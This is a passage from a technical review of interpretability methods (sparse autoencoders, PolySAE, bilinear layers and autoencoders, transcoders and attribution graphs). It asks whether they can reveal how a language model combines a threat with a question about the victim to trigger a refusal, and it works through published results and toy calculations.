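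No single cause explains the losses. In the smallest model, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used that information. Absorption is probably not the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it lost latents in much the same way. Interference between overlapping directions may contribute. When Bolik and colleagues added random combinations of latent directions to the activations, some layers lost a similar share of latents, but unlike with real phrases, the losses did not increase with depth.

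SAEs can represent a combination of features by activating the latents for each one. In artificial data made by adding independent features, sufficiently wide SAEs kept nearly all the expected latents when two features occurred together. This makes it more likely that latents go missing on real activations because of some property of those activations, such as features that depend on context.

The lost-latent rate may exaggerate the problem, since it counts a barely active latent the same as a strong one. Some losses may also be correct. If a latent represents "a noun directly after *a*", it should switch off when an adjective comes between them. Still, comparing lists of active latents is a noisy way to look for a combination. Replacing "thank" with "hurt" in the Alex prompt will probably change many latents at the question's tokens, and most of those changes may be unrelated to the danger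 to Alex.

### A rare combination may have no latent

The search fails if the SAE never learned a latent for the combination. Templeton and colleagues found similar gaps in 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but their largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" compared how often chemical elements, cities, animals and foods occur in text with whether they had their own latents in three SAEs. It counted a latent as working if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of working latents. The largest SAE had only about 12 million working latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents to have an even chance of getting its own.

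Combinations are rarer than their parts, so a dictionary must be far larger to include them. Suppose that threats occur once in 100,000 tokens, and so do questions about someone's hours. A dictionary with about 100,000 working latents could be expected to include both. If the two were independent, they would occur together once in 10 billion tokens, and a dictionary would need about 10 billion working latents to include the combination. That is about 800 times as many as Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary has. People who make threats are more likely than others to ask where the victim will be, so the combination is more common than independence implies. But even if it were 100 times more common, the dictionary would need about 100 million working latents.

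The rule comes from single-word concepts in one model, and newer training methods may need fewer latents. Researchers could also train an SAE on text that contains many threats, so that the combination is no longer rare. But they would have to know in advance which combination to include, and one of the main advantages of an SAE over a probe is that it doesn't require this.

The information may still be available from several latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an SAE could identify through a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. In Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues found that no single latent matched tokens that begin with a space and a capital letter, and that the best match was the set of tokens on which two latents were both active. In other cases, the overlap between two latents had a meaning that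 neither had alone. For example, a latent for ancient names and another for outdated words were both active on words such as "ancient" and "fossil". Zhang and colleagues could describe 31% of such overlaps well with a simple rule. Others seemed meaningless, even when the two latents were active together much more often than expected by chance.

A search should therefore include pairs of latents as well as single ones. If the threat and question latents are both active on the harmful prompt, a misuse detector could use them to raise an alarm. However, the fact that both are active would not show that the model itself combines them.

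### Do the effects of latents add up?

If an SAE has latents only for the parts, later layers may still combine their effects. Ma and colleagues measure this with the *additivity residual*, the quantity behind the interaction percentages given earlier. They calculate it for one prompt at a time:

1. Take the 16 strongest latents at one layer and one token.
2. Keep each of these latents with a probability of one half, and subtract the others from the activation. Leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.
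3. Let the later layers run and record the behaviour as a number, such as the model's raw score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. Do this for 384 subsets of the 16 latents.
4. Use 256 of the subsets to fit a sum with a constant and one number for the effect of each latent.
5. Predict the behaviour for the other 128 subsets. Divide the average squared error by the variance of the behaviour.

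A residual of 0 means that the behaviour is exactly the sum of the separate effects, and a residual of 5% means that the sum explains 95% of the variance. A pure AND of two latents has a residual of 33% when each latent is present half the time.

These are the median residuals for three models and six behaviours, with 1,000 prompts for each combination:

| Behaviour | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
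|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Identifying an indirect object | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Comparing two numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

Separate effects explain more than 90% of the variance in every case. The later layers' almost linear response to any small change doesn't fully account for this. When the researchers replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them, which had the same total and covered the same space, the residual was higher in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, it was 12.0% for the mixtures and 2.2% for the latents on the same 100 prompts. The gap was sometimes negligible, as on the number-comparison task in the same model (6.6% for the mixtures and 6.5% for the latents).

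Adding a term for each pair of latents accounted for much of what the sum missed, raising the average rank correlation between predicted and actual behaviour from 0.978 to 0.996. The gain is small because the simple sum already ranked the subsets well. Replacing the pair terms with the same number of randomly chosen terms for groups of three gave worse predictions in all 18 settings, so the improvement did not come merely from having more parameters.

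The layers in the table are fairly late, and interactions were usually larger in earlier layers. For copying, recalling facts and identifying indirect objects, the residual at the earliest layers tested ranged from 11% to 28%. Earlier latents pass through more of the model's nonlinear computation before they affect the output. A refusal that depends on both a threat and a question might therefore show a larger interaction if researchers ablate latents before the model has combined the two.

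Interactions were also much larger when Ma and colleagues added latents instead of removing them. They added 16 fixed latent directions to Llama 3.1 8B in 1,024 different combinations and measured its accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The separate effects left 64% of the variance unexplained. Adding pair terms reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. Part of the remaining unexplained variance probably arises because accuracy changes only when the model switches to a different answer. Pair terms did not help in every subject, and for law they raised the unexplained variance from 77% to 93%.

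None of the main tests concerns harm, and a small residual would not rule out an important combination. Suppose that 14 of the 16 latents each add 1 to a refusal score, and the other two together add 1 only when both are present. The 14 separate effects have a variance of 14 × ¼ = 3.5. The AND has a variance of 3/16, and adding up separate effects leaves a variance of 1/16 unexplained. The residual is then (1/16) / (3.5 + 3/16), or about 1.7%, smaller than most of the values in the table, because the 14 separate effects make up most of the variance.

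The residual can also be small because the model has already combined the parts. If one of the 16 latents is a composed latent for the threat and the question, its effect on the refusal counts as a single separate effect. The residual measures how later layers combine the latents, so it can't show whether each latent represents one feature or several.

For the Alex example, testing the relevant pair directly would be more informative. Researchers could measure the model's tendency to refuse the harmful prompt after ablating the threat latent, the question latent, both, and neither, then calculate the interaction contrast. If the latents are active on several tokens, researchers would have to ablate them on all of those tokens, because later layers could otherwise recover the threat from a token that still contains it.

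### Could a larger dictionary hold everything?

One reply to these problems is that a large enough dictionary could hold latents for both the parts and their combination, as Koromilas and colleagues accept. This would be enough for a detector, even if the latents for the parts were inactive whenever the latent for the combination was active.

The reply is less convincing for an SAE that is supposed to explain the model. Having all three latents in the dictionary doesn't mean they will be active together. Using all three to reconstruct u + v incurs a larger sparsity penalty than using the composed latent alone, so training pushes the SAE to switch off the latents for the parts. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs, which suggests that adding latents could make this worse.

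A larger dictionary may also divide the combination too finely. In the extreme case, an SAE could have one latent for every distinct activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active latent, but it would not show what different prompts have in common. A threat against Alex followed by a question about Alex's hours would activate one latent, and the same threat and question about Maria would activate another, so a detector built from the first latent would miss the prompt about Maria.

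Even if a sparse autoencoder had one general latent for the combination, that latent would not show how it relates to the latents for the combination's parts. PolySAE's product terms are meant to represent this relationship.

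## Adding product terms to the decomposition

The product of two features' strengths is zero when either feature is missing, so it describes a combination more directly than a sum does. Some researchers have built product terms into the language model itself, through layers that multiply, while others have added them to the tools that decompose an ordinary model's activations.

### A layer that multiplies

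A *bilinear layer* takes the place of a standard MLP. Its main step is:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here x is the activation, W and V are matrices of weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each unit of the layer computes two weighted sums of the activation and multiplies them. A final matrix combines the units' results into the layer's output.

Suppose researchers want to know what makes the layer write along one output direction, such as a direction that leads to refusal. Every unit contributes a product of two weighted sums, so the total is a weighted sum of products xᵢxⱼ of numbers in the activation. The weights form the *interaction matrix* Q, and the output along the chosen direction is xᵀQx. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, researchers can average each pair of mirrored entries in Q without changing the output. They can then split Q into perpendicular directions e₁, e₂ and so on, called eigenvectors,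 each with its own weight λ, called an eigenvalue:

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

The term e₁·x measures how far the activation extends along e₁. The formula reproduces the layer's output exactly.

For the Alex example, let a be the direction for the question and b the direction for the threat, perpendicular and of length 1. The activation extends by p along a and by q along b. The matrix Q = ½(abᵀ + baᵀ) then gives xᵀQx = pq, the product of the two strengths. Its eigenvectors are (a + b)/√2, with eigenvalue +½, and (a − b)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. All its other eigenvalues are zero, so:

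pq = ¼(p + q)² − ¼(p − q)²

| Prompt | p | q | ¼(p + q)² | ¼(p − q)² | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question only | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Threat only | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both strengths negative | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When only one part is present, the two squares cancel. A large positive eigenvalue alongside an equally large negative one is therefore a sign of an AND. One eigenvector is the question plus the threat and the other is the question minus the threat, so researchers have to read them as a pair.

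### Two negatives make a positive

The last row of the table shows a flaw. If the activation is negative along both directions, the output is the same as for the harmful prompt. For example, the direction for a threat might run from affection to hostility, so an affectionate message would have a negative strength.

Strengths can also be negative only because of where zero is set. If researchers measure them relative to the average of a balanced four-cell test, a part has a strength of 0.5 when present and −0.5 when absent. The product of two strengths is then 0.25 whether both parts are present or both are absent. Adding 0.5 to each strength before multiplying restores the AND. This doesn't help with strongly negative values, because two strengths of −2 become −1.5 each and their product is 2.25.

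Replacing negative strengths with zero before multiplying removes the flaw. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes *KronSAE*, a sparse autoencoder design that does this for pairs of strengths and takes the square root of each product. The result is zero if either strength is zero or negative. Because of the square root, halving both strengths halves the result instead of cutting it to a quarter.

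Ignoring the sign is useful in some tasks. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained a small image classifier to output "true" if a picture resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. One eigenvector was enough, because squaring gives the same result for a picture and its negative.

Squaring also makes it harder to interpret an eigenvector. In *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier paper on digit classifiers, the three images that most strongly activated the main positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that responded to horizontal lines probably cancelled this error. Another eigenvector seemed to represent 1s with two slants, one in its positive part and the other in its negative part.

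### A negation circuit in a small language model

Pearce and colleagues also trained three language models with bilinear layers. One had 6 layers and 33 million parameters and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. The other two had 162 and 335 million parameters and learned from web text. The researchers trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the bilinear layers, and used the layers' weights to calculate how strongly each pair of input latents affects each output latent.

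Their main example, which they say they hand-picked, comes from the smallest model. Suppose the story so far makes a negative word such as "bad" or "sad" likely, but the current word is "not", so a positive word becomes a better guess. One output latent in layer 4 makes this change. It is active on words such as "not" and "never", and it makes "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely. Input latents that favour negative words interact strongly with those for negation, but neither kind has much effect on this output latent by itself.

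The interaction matrix for this latent has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. The pattern is almost the same as in the worked example, with the favoured word and the negation replacing the question and the threat. An input latent for a negative word activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. If a negation latent is also active, the positive eigenvector dominates.

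The two eigenvectors describe the latent only roughly. Their combined output has a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's actual strength, so it explains about 44% of the variation. When only inputs on which the latent is active are counted, the correlation is 0.76, or about 58% of the variation.

Pearce and colleagues also checked many latents in one layer of each model. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most latents, two gave more than 0.75. These figures include only inputs on which the latent was active. They don't measure how often the approximation is high when the latent is off, so a detector based on it could raise many false alarms.

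The figures also depend on how long the SAE is trained. For the largest model, training the SAE 16 times as long raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. A poor fit may therefore be due to too little SAE training rather than a complicated computation in the layer.

For conjunctive harm, the main advantage of this method is that researchers can calculate interactions from the weights, without an SAE latent for the rare combination or any examples of it. They need only latents for the threat and the question, and an output direction for refusal. That direction still has to be a good one, and in deep models Pearce and colleagues took theirs from SAEs.

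### How close current models come

Many open language models already use a layer that multiplies two weighted sums, but they pass one of the sums, called the gate, through a curve first. In the common version, SwiGLU, a gate value z becomes z × sigmoid(z), where sigmoid is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. Large positive values hardly change and large negative ones become almost zero. The table compares the two kinds of unit when both of their weighted sums have the same value:

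| Value of both sums | Bilinear unit | SwiGLU unit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| −3 | 9 | 0.43 |

A SwiGLU unit is close to a bilinear one when the gate is strongly positive. It makes a better AND in one respect, because it largely avoids the problem of two negatives multiplying to a positive. But its output isn't exactly xᵀQx, so the eigenvectors of an interaction matrix don't fully describe it.

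Bilinear layers, which leave out the curved activation function in SwiGLU, perform almost as well as SwiGLU layers. Pearce and colleagues trained 6-layer models of both kinds on the same amount of text, and the loss (average prediction error) was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. With equal training time, the gap shrank to 1.337 versus 1.336 because the bilinear model ran faster.

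They also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters. They gradually straightened the curve over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept its curve and trained on the same text. Researchers could analyse a converted model exactly, but a threat-and-question circuit they found there might not exist in the original.

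Another approach is to choose a curve that changes the weights' structure less. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, designed one that reduces large gate values but keeps their sign. In image classifiers, the most important eigenvectors of layers with this curve had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer (1 means the same direction). A small language model with this curve reached a loss of 1.902, compared with 1.904 for SwiGLU and 1.907 for bilinear layers. However, because the curve keeps the sign, two negative sums still give a positive output, which would be about 3.6 in the last row of the table above.

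### Autoencoders that multiply activations

Researchers can analyse an unmodified model by putting the products in the analysis tool instead. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) does this for a layer of Qwen3 0.6B. Each latent in a *bilinear autoencoder* is the product of two weighted sums of the activation, like a unit of a bilinear layer. The decoder rebuilds the products of all pairs of numbers in the activation, written xxᵀ, rather than the activation itself. An activation with 1,024 numbers has about a million such products, which the autoencoder must describe with 16,384 latents. The researchers use an algebraic shortcut to calculate the error during training without writing out the products.

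This target has an important consequence for combinations. Suppose the model stores only the parts, so that x = pa + qb. Then:

xxᵀ = p²aaᵀ + q²bbᵀ + pq(abᵀ + baᵀ)

The last term appears whenever both parts are present, even though the model has no direction for the combination. A bilinear autoencoder could therefore learn a latent for a threat and a question together just because they occur in the same activation. This latent could be useful in a detector, but it would not show that the model had combined the parts.

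*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compares three autoencoder designs on Qwen 3.5 0.8B, each with 8,192 latents. An *atomic* latent is the square of one weighted sum. A *composite* latent combines a few squares, about 16 on average, with positive or negative weights. A *quadratic* latent can combine any number of squares. In every layer tested, quadratic latents reconstructed the products best and atomic ones worst. Five directions described most composite latents well, but most quadratic latents needed many more, which made them harder to interpret.

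The researchers describe the sum of two squares as a conjunction detector, but like an ordinary sum, it can score one strong feature above two weaker features that occur together. An extremely violent threat (strength 2) without a question scores 2² + 0² = 4, while an ordinary threat (1) with an indirect question (0.4) scores 1² + 0.4² = 1.16. A true product needs one square with a positive weight and one with a negative weight, as in the worked example. Composite latents can have this form, but training doesn't require it.

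In most layers, bilinear autoencoders also reconstructed the products better than an ordinary SAE with 32 active latents, after a correction for the different targets. The comparison somewhat favors the bilinear autoencoders, because their latents have no cut-off at zero, so thousands of them can each contribute a little.

Individual latents were also unstable. They agreed by just 15 to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training favoured sparsity, although the autoencoders as a whole captured much the same information. A latent for the combination in one autoencoder might have no close match in another. Dooms and colleagues leave probing with these latents and ablating them to future work.

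### PolySAE: multiplying latents

PolySAE, which Koromilas and colleagues developed, multiplies the strengths of sparse latents. Its encoder is that of an ordinary SAE, so each latent still responds to one direction in the activation. In the main experiments, it keeps the 64 strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then adds terms for pairs and triples of latents:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + Σ fᵢfⱼdᵢⱼ + Σ fᵢfⱼfₖdᵢⱼₖ

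If the model's activation contains an extra component when a threat and a question occur together, the product term for this pair can reproduce that component while the separate latents for the threat and the question stay active. An ordinary SAE would need a composed latent that represents the combination. Latent strengths are never negative, so multiplying two negative strengths can't produce a false positive.

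With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 numbers, giving each pair its own direction would take about 103 billion parameters. PolySAE avoids this with a shared low-rank projection:

1. Give every latent a list of 768 learned numbers. The linear term uses the whole list, and the product terms use only the first 64 numbers.
2. Multiply each active latent's list by the latent's strength, and add up the lists. This gives 64 totals for the product terms.
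3. Square each total for the pair term, and cube it for the triple term.
4. Use the 64 squares as the strengths of 64 output directions, and the 64 cubes as the strengths of another 64.

Squaring a total produces product terms. If the total is 0.5p + 0.4q, its square is 0.25p² + 0.16q² + 0.4pq, and the last term is nonzero only when both p and q are. The other two terms involve only one part each, so a large quadratic term isn't necessarily an interaction. When p and q are each either 0 or 1, the interaction contrast removes those two terms and leaves 0.81 − 0.25 − 0.16 + 0 = 0.4.

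Sharing also means that all 134 million pairs use the same 64 output directions in different proportions. A pair that never occurs in training still gets a direction, determined by what its two latents do in other pairs. Koromilas and colleagues trained on 300 to 500 million tokens, and a threat and a question about the victim's hours may never occur together in that much text. The effect of that combination in PolySAE would then be extrapolated from other pairs. This could be an advantage over a composed latent, which needs examples of the combination, but nobody has tested how accurate the extrapolation is.

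### What the PolySAE results show

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs and ordinary SAEs on four models with three sparsity rules. To test the latents, they chose the one that best separated two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and used it as a classifier. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are correct) with recall. They then repeated the test with five latents. These are the averages over six tasks and the three sparsity rules:

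| Model | SAE, one latent | PolySAE, one latent | SAE, five latents | PolySAE, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| Pythia 410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 86.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 87.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

PolySAE's average advantage is about 8 points when the classifiers use one latent and between 5 and 6 points when they use five. In Gemma 2 2B, the largest and most recent of the four models, the advantage almost disappears with five latents. The classifiers use the strengths of individual latents, not the product terms, so the results suggest that training with product terms makes single latents more informative. They don't show that the product terms represent combinations.

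Reconstruction is a more direct test. If activations contain many components that depend on products, adding product terms should reduce the error. The error fell in only 3 of the 12 comparisons, stayed the same in 2 and rose slightly in 7. Replacing the activations with either kind of reconstruction preserved the model's predictions about equally well. These results provide little evidence that these models' activations contain much that a sum of latents misses. However, important combinations may be too rare to affect the average error, or 64 shared directions may be too few to capture them.

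Koromilas and colleagues also checked whether the pair terms merely reflect which latents often occur together. In GPT-2 Small, the size of a pair's term correlated at only 0.06 with how often the two latents were active on the same token. For the ordinary SAE, they used the covariance between latents' strengths instead, which correlated at 0.82 with co-occurrence. That high correlation is unsurprising because covariance itself measures how latents occur together. The low correlation for the pair terms rules out the explanation that they merely reflect co-occurrence, but random weights would also have a correlation near zero.

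To see whether the pairs were meaningful, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 of them. They gave it the words that most activated each latent and sentences in which both were active, and asked it to rate how well the sentences matched the combined concept. About 12% of the pairs scored above 0.9. The researchers did not report scores for random pairs. Also, a sentence in which latents for stars and coffee are both active may well be about Starbucks even if their product term does nothing.

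The steering experiment has a similar limitation. Koromilas and colleagues took pairs of latents, such as those for Canada and oil, added both latents' directions (dᵢ + dⱼ) to GPT-2's activations, and checked whether a word for the combination, such as "Keystone" (an oil pipeline from Canada), became more likely. PolySAE's directions did better than the ordinary SAE's for 21 of 27 concepts. But the researchers did not add the direction of the product term, dᵢⱼ. The experiment therefore shows that PolySAE's individual latents are useful for steering, but it did not test whether the product terms affect what the model writes.

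### Which products to use

Multiplying latents gives results that are easier to read, because if the threat and question latents have clear meanings, their product does too. But the product is only as reliable as its latents. If absorption switches off the threat latent whenever the question is also present, the product is zero for exactly the combination it should detect. PolySAE still limits the number of active latents, so it doesn't remove the incentive for absorption.

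Products of raw activations don't depend on having the right latents. They can also check whether the threat and the question concern the same person, which is difficult for a product of two latents. Suppose that the activation stores the identity of the threatened person as one list of numbers, t, and the identity of the person in the question as another list, s, in the same code. A bilinear form can compute:

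t₁s₁ + t₂s₂ + … + tₖsₖ

This sum is large when the two lists match, even for a name that never appeared in training. Here it helps that two negatives multiply to a positive, because two matching negative numbers are evidence that the person is the same. Each product needs two eigenvectors, so comparing lists of 20 numbers takes 40 eigenvectors. An approximation with only two would miss most of the comparison. This example doesn't show whether language models store identities in a form that allows such a comparison.

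Neither kind of product helps until a single activation holds both parts.

### Costs and the missing test

On GPT-2 Small, PolySAE has only 2.7% more parameters than an ordinary SAE with the same number of latents. On Gemma 2 2B it has about 8% more, because one of the added matrices grows with the square of the activation's length. Training on GPT-2 took 18 minutes longer and used 1.2 gigabytes more memory. A bilinear autoencoder's computing time grows with the square of the number of latents, so ten times as many latents would take about a hundred times as long. A bilinear autoencoder with 34 million latents, the size of the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet, would need far more computing time than is practical.

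The product terms make activations harder to interpret. With 64 active latents, an ordinary SAE adds 64 directions to an activation, and a researcher can inspect them one at a time. PolySAE also has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. Most of their terms may be negligible, but a researcher has to check which ones aren't. A latent's effect also depends on which other latents are active, so listing the texts that activate it doesn't fully describe that effect.

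None of these methods has been tested on conjunctive harm. The closest case is the negation circuit, where one word reverses the effect of others. The PolySAE tasks involve ordinary subjects such as news topics, professions and programming languages, and Dooms and Gauderis list verifying safety properties as future work. The field is also small. The August 2026 survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* counts only three substantive works on interpretability among the methods it covers, including the work on bilinear MLPs. Polynomial safety probes use products to detect misuse, but they learn from labelled examples and don't decompose the activation.

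PolySAE would make a test on the Alex prompts fairly simple. Researchers would first check that the threat and question latents both stay active on the harmful prompt. They would then subtract only the term for this pair from the activation, leaving the latents' own directions in place, and see whether the model still refuses. As a control, they would subtract the term for an unrelated pair, scaled to the same size. If the model stopped refusing only when they subtracted the threat-and-question term, it would be using a component for the combination that a sum of the two latents leaves out.

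## Tracing how the combination is computed with transcoders

An SAE or a PolySAE describes an activation at one point in the model, so neither shows how the model produced a component that represents a threat and a question together. Transcoders approximate the model's MLPs, so researchers can use their latents to trace a computation from the words of a prompt to a refusal. The main risk is that a latent that requires both the threat and the question can look identical, in a diagram of that computation, to a latent that requires only one of them.

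### A latent as an AND gate

The 2024 paper *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* explains that transcoders imitate an MLP instead of reconstructing an activation because tracing how one SAE latent affects another through an MLP quickly becomes unmanageable. An SAE latent typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. A transcoder replaces the neurons with a few active latents, each with a single threshold.

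The threshold lets a latent work as an AND gate, as in an SAE's encoder. If the threat and the question each add 1 to the latent's input and the bias (a constant) adds −1.5, the latent's strength is 0.5 when both are present and 0 otherwise.

Such a latent doesn't prove that the MLP combines the parts. The MLP might respond to each part separately and add the two results to its output. A single latent that writes both results would reconstruct this output on the harmful prompt as well as two separate latents would, and the sparsity rule favours one active latent over two, as in an SAE. Researchers can check for this without a transcoder by applying the interaction contrast to the MLP's average input and output in the four cells. If the contrast is close to zero in the input and large in the output, the MLP produced the combination.

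A single threshold also limits what a latent can detect. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call this limit the parallelogram constraint. Let z(a, b) be a latent's input, including the bias, when the user threatens person a and asks about person b. It is a sum of one amount for the threatened person, another for the person in the question, and a constant. Therefore:

z(Alex, Alex) + z(Maria, Maria) = z(Alex, Maria) + z(Maria, Alex)

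If the latent is active for both matching prompts, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. This means the latent is also active for a prompt that threatens one person and asks about the other. A transcoder can avoid this false alarm by having separate latents for Alex and Maria. The model can also prevent it by comparing the names at an earlier step.

Ameisen and colleagues found separate latents of this kind in arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one latent responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. It then activates a more general latent for sums ending in 5, which also receives input from latents for other pairs of final digits, such as 7 and 8.

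### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each latent reads the activation at one layer and helps to predict the output of the MLP at that layer and every later one. Their largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, of which an average of 235 were active on a token. They build an attribution graph for one prompt in four steps:

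1. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's latents. Add the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs as a fixed error term, so that the rebuilt model gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
2. Freeze attention, which means fixing how much each token draws from each earlier token at the values from the original run. Freeze the factors that rescale the activations too.
3. Split each latent's input into contributions. This is exact because the latents' thresholds are now the only nonlinear steps. One latent's contribution to another is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.
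4. Remove the latents and connections that matter least to the output, then group latents that play similar roles by hand.

For example, a threat latent with strength 4 and a connection of weight 0.25 contributes 1 to the input of a refusal latent. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections. The default settings for the last step remove about 90% of the graph's nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

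The graph leaves out inactive latents, which is a problem for harms whose formula contains a NOT, such as an unauthorised request to adapt a malicious program. If a latent for authorisation would normally suppress a refusal, the graph of a refused request doesn't show that this latent was inactive. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless circuit of this type in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Latents for being unable to answer are active by default, and latents for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore says which sport Michael Jordan plays but apologises when asked about the invented Michael Batkin. To find such latents, the researchers compared pairs of prompts like these and examined the latents that were active on at least one.

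### Two gates that look the same

Suppose that the threat and the question each contribute 1 to a refusal latent. The graph shows two equal connections, which suggests that the latent needs both. Whether it does depends on the bias:

| | Bias −1.5 (AND) | Bias −0.5 (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the threat | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution of the question | 1 | 1 |
| Strength with both | 0.5 | 1.5 |
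| Strength without the threat | 0 | 0.5 |
| Strength without the question | 0 | 0.5 |
| Strength with neither | 0 | 0 |

Removing one input turns off the AND gate but not the OR gate, which would also respond to anyone who asks when a colleague leaves work. The interaction contrast of the strengths is 0.5 for both gates (0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 for AND and 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 for OR), so researchers have to look at the separate cells to distinguish them.

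The general rule follows from the latent's input. Let t and s be the contributions of the threat and the question, both positive, and let r be everything else, including the bias. The latent is active on the harmful prompt, so t + s + r is positive. Removing the threat leaves s + r, removing the question leaves t + r, and removing both leaves r. The possible results are:

- If either removal turns the latent off, it is an AND gate.
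- If neither removal turns it off but removing both does, it is an OR gate.
- If only removing the threat turns it off, the threat is enough without the question, and the same applies in reverse.
- If it stays on even without both, other inputs are enough to activate it.

Researchers need to ablate the parts both separately and together, because separate ablations alone can't distinguish an OR gate from a latent that depends on neither part. For one latent in the transcoder, they could calculate the effects of these ablations from the contributions and the bias. But a refusal usually depends on many latents in several layers, and the original model may work differently from the transcoder, so the final test is to ablate the latents in the original model and see whether it still refuses.

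To distinguish an AND gate from an OR gate, the ablation must set the latents to zero. If researchers set the threat latent to −2 times its original strength, it contributes −2 and the OR gate's input becomes −2 + 1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The OR gate turns off, just like the AND gate. Even −1 times the original strength is enough to turn it off. Ameisen and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues mostly used negative values. Ameisen and colleagues connect this choice with the part of the model's activity that their latents don't explain. Interventions with negative values can show that a group of latents matters, but not which kind of gate it feeds.

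### A state joined with "capital"

In the best-known harmless example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the attribution graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activate others that make the model name a capital. Both groups then contribute to latents for saying "Austin". The Dallas latents also connect directly to "Austin", so the model partly bypasses the Texas step.

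Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group in the original model by setting it to −2 times its original strength. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports these results for the two groups that start the computation:

| Group inhibited | Effect on other latents | Most likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Austin (98%) |
| Dallas | Texas and "say Austin" weaken, while "say a capital" hardly changes | Albany (34%), Sacramento (33%) |
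| Capital | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, while Texas hardly changes | Texas (66%) |

They also replaced the state. When they inhibited the Texas latents and activated California latents taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability. Latents for Georgia produced "Atlanta" (78%), and latents for British Columbia, which they had to activate more strongly, produced "Victoria" (92%). This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state, since nothing else in the prompt points to Sacramento.

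The evidence for an AND gate is weaker. Suppose the Texas latents add 2 to the scores of Austin, Houston and other places in Texas, and the capital latents add 2 to the scores of Austin, Sacramento and other capitals. Austin then scores 4 and the others score 2. Austin loses its lead if either group is removed, even though the model only adds two separate effects. The "say Austin" latents may still be AND gates, but the negative interventions would also turn off an OR gate. Researchers could test this by setting the Texas group and the "say a capital" group to zero, first separately and then together, and measuring the "say Austin" latents directly.

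### A refusal that depends on two cleaning products

The same paper includes a real example of harm that depends on a combination. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing the two produces a toxic gas, but it will advertise either product alone. The model's refusal behaviour is therefore a logical AND of the two products.

The attribution graph has latents for the individual words, latents for the dangers of mixing these products, and a chain of latents that leads from "harmful request" to a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues made three interventions, again with negative strengths:

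- Inhibiting the latents for the dangers of mixing made the model write the advertisement. It added a warning later, after its own answer had mentioned both products.
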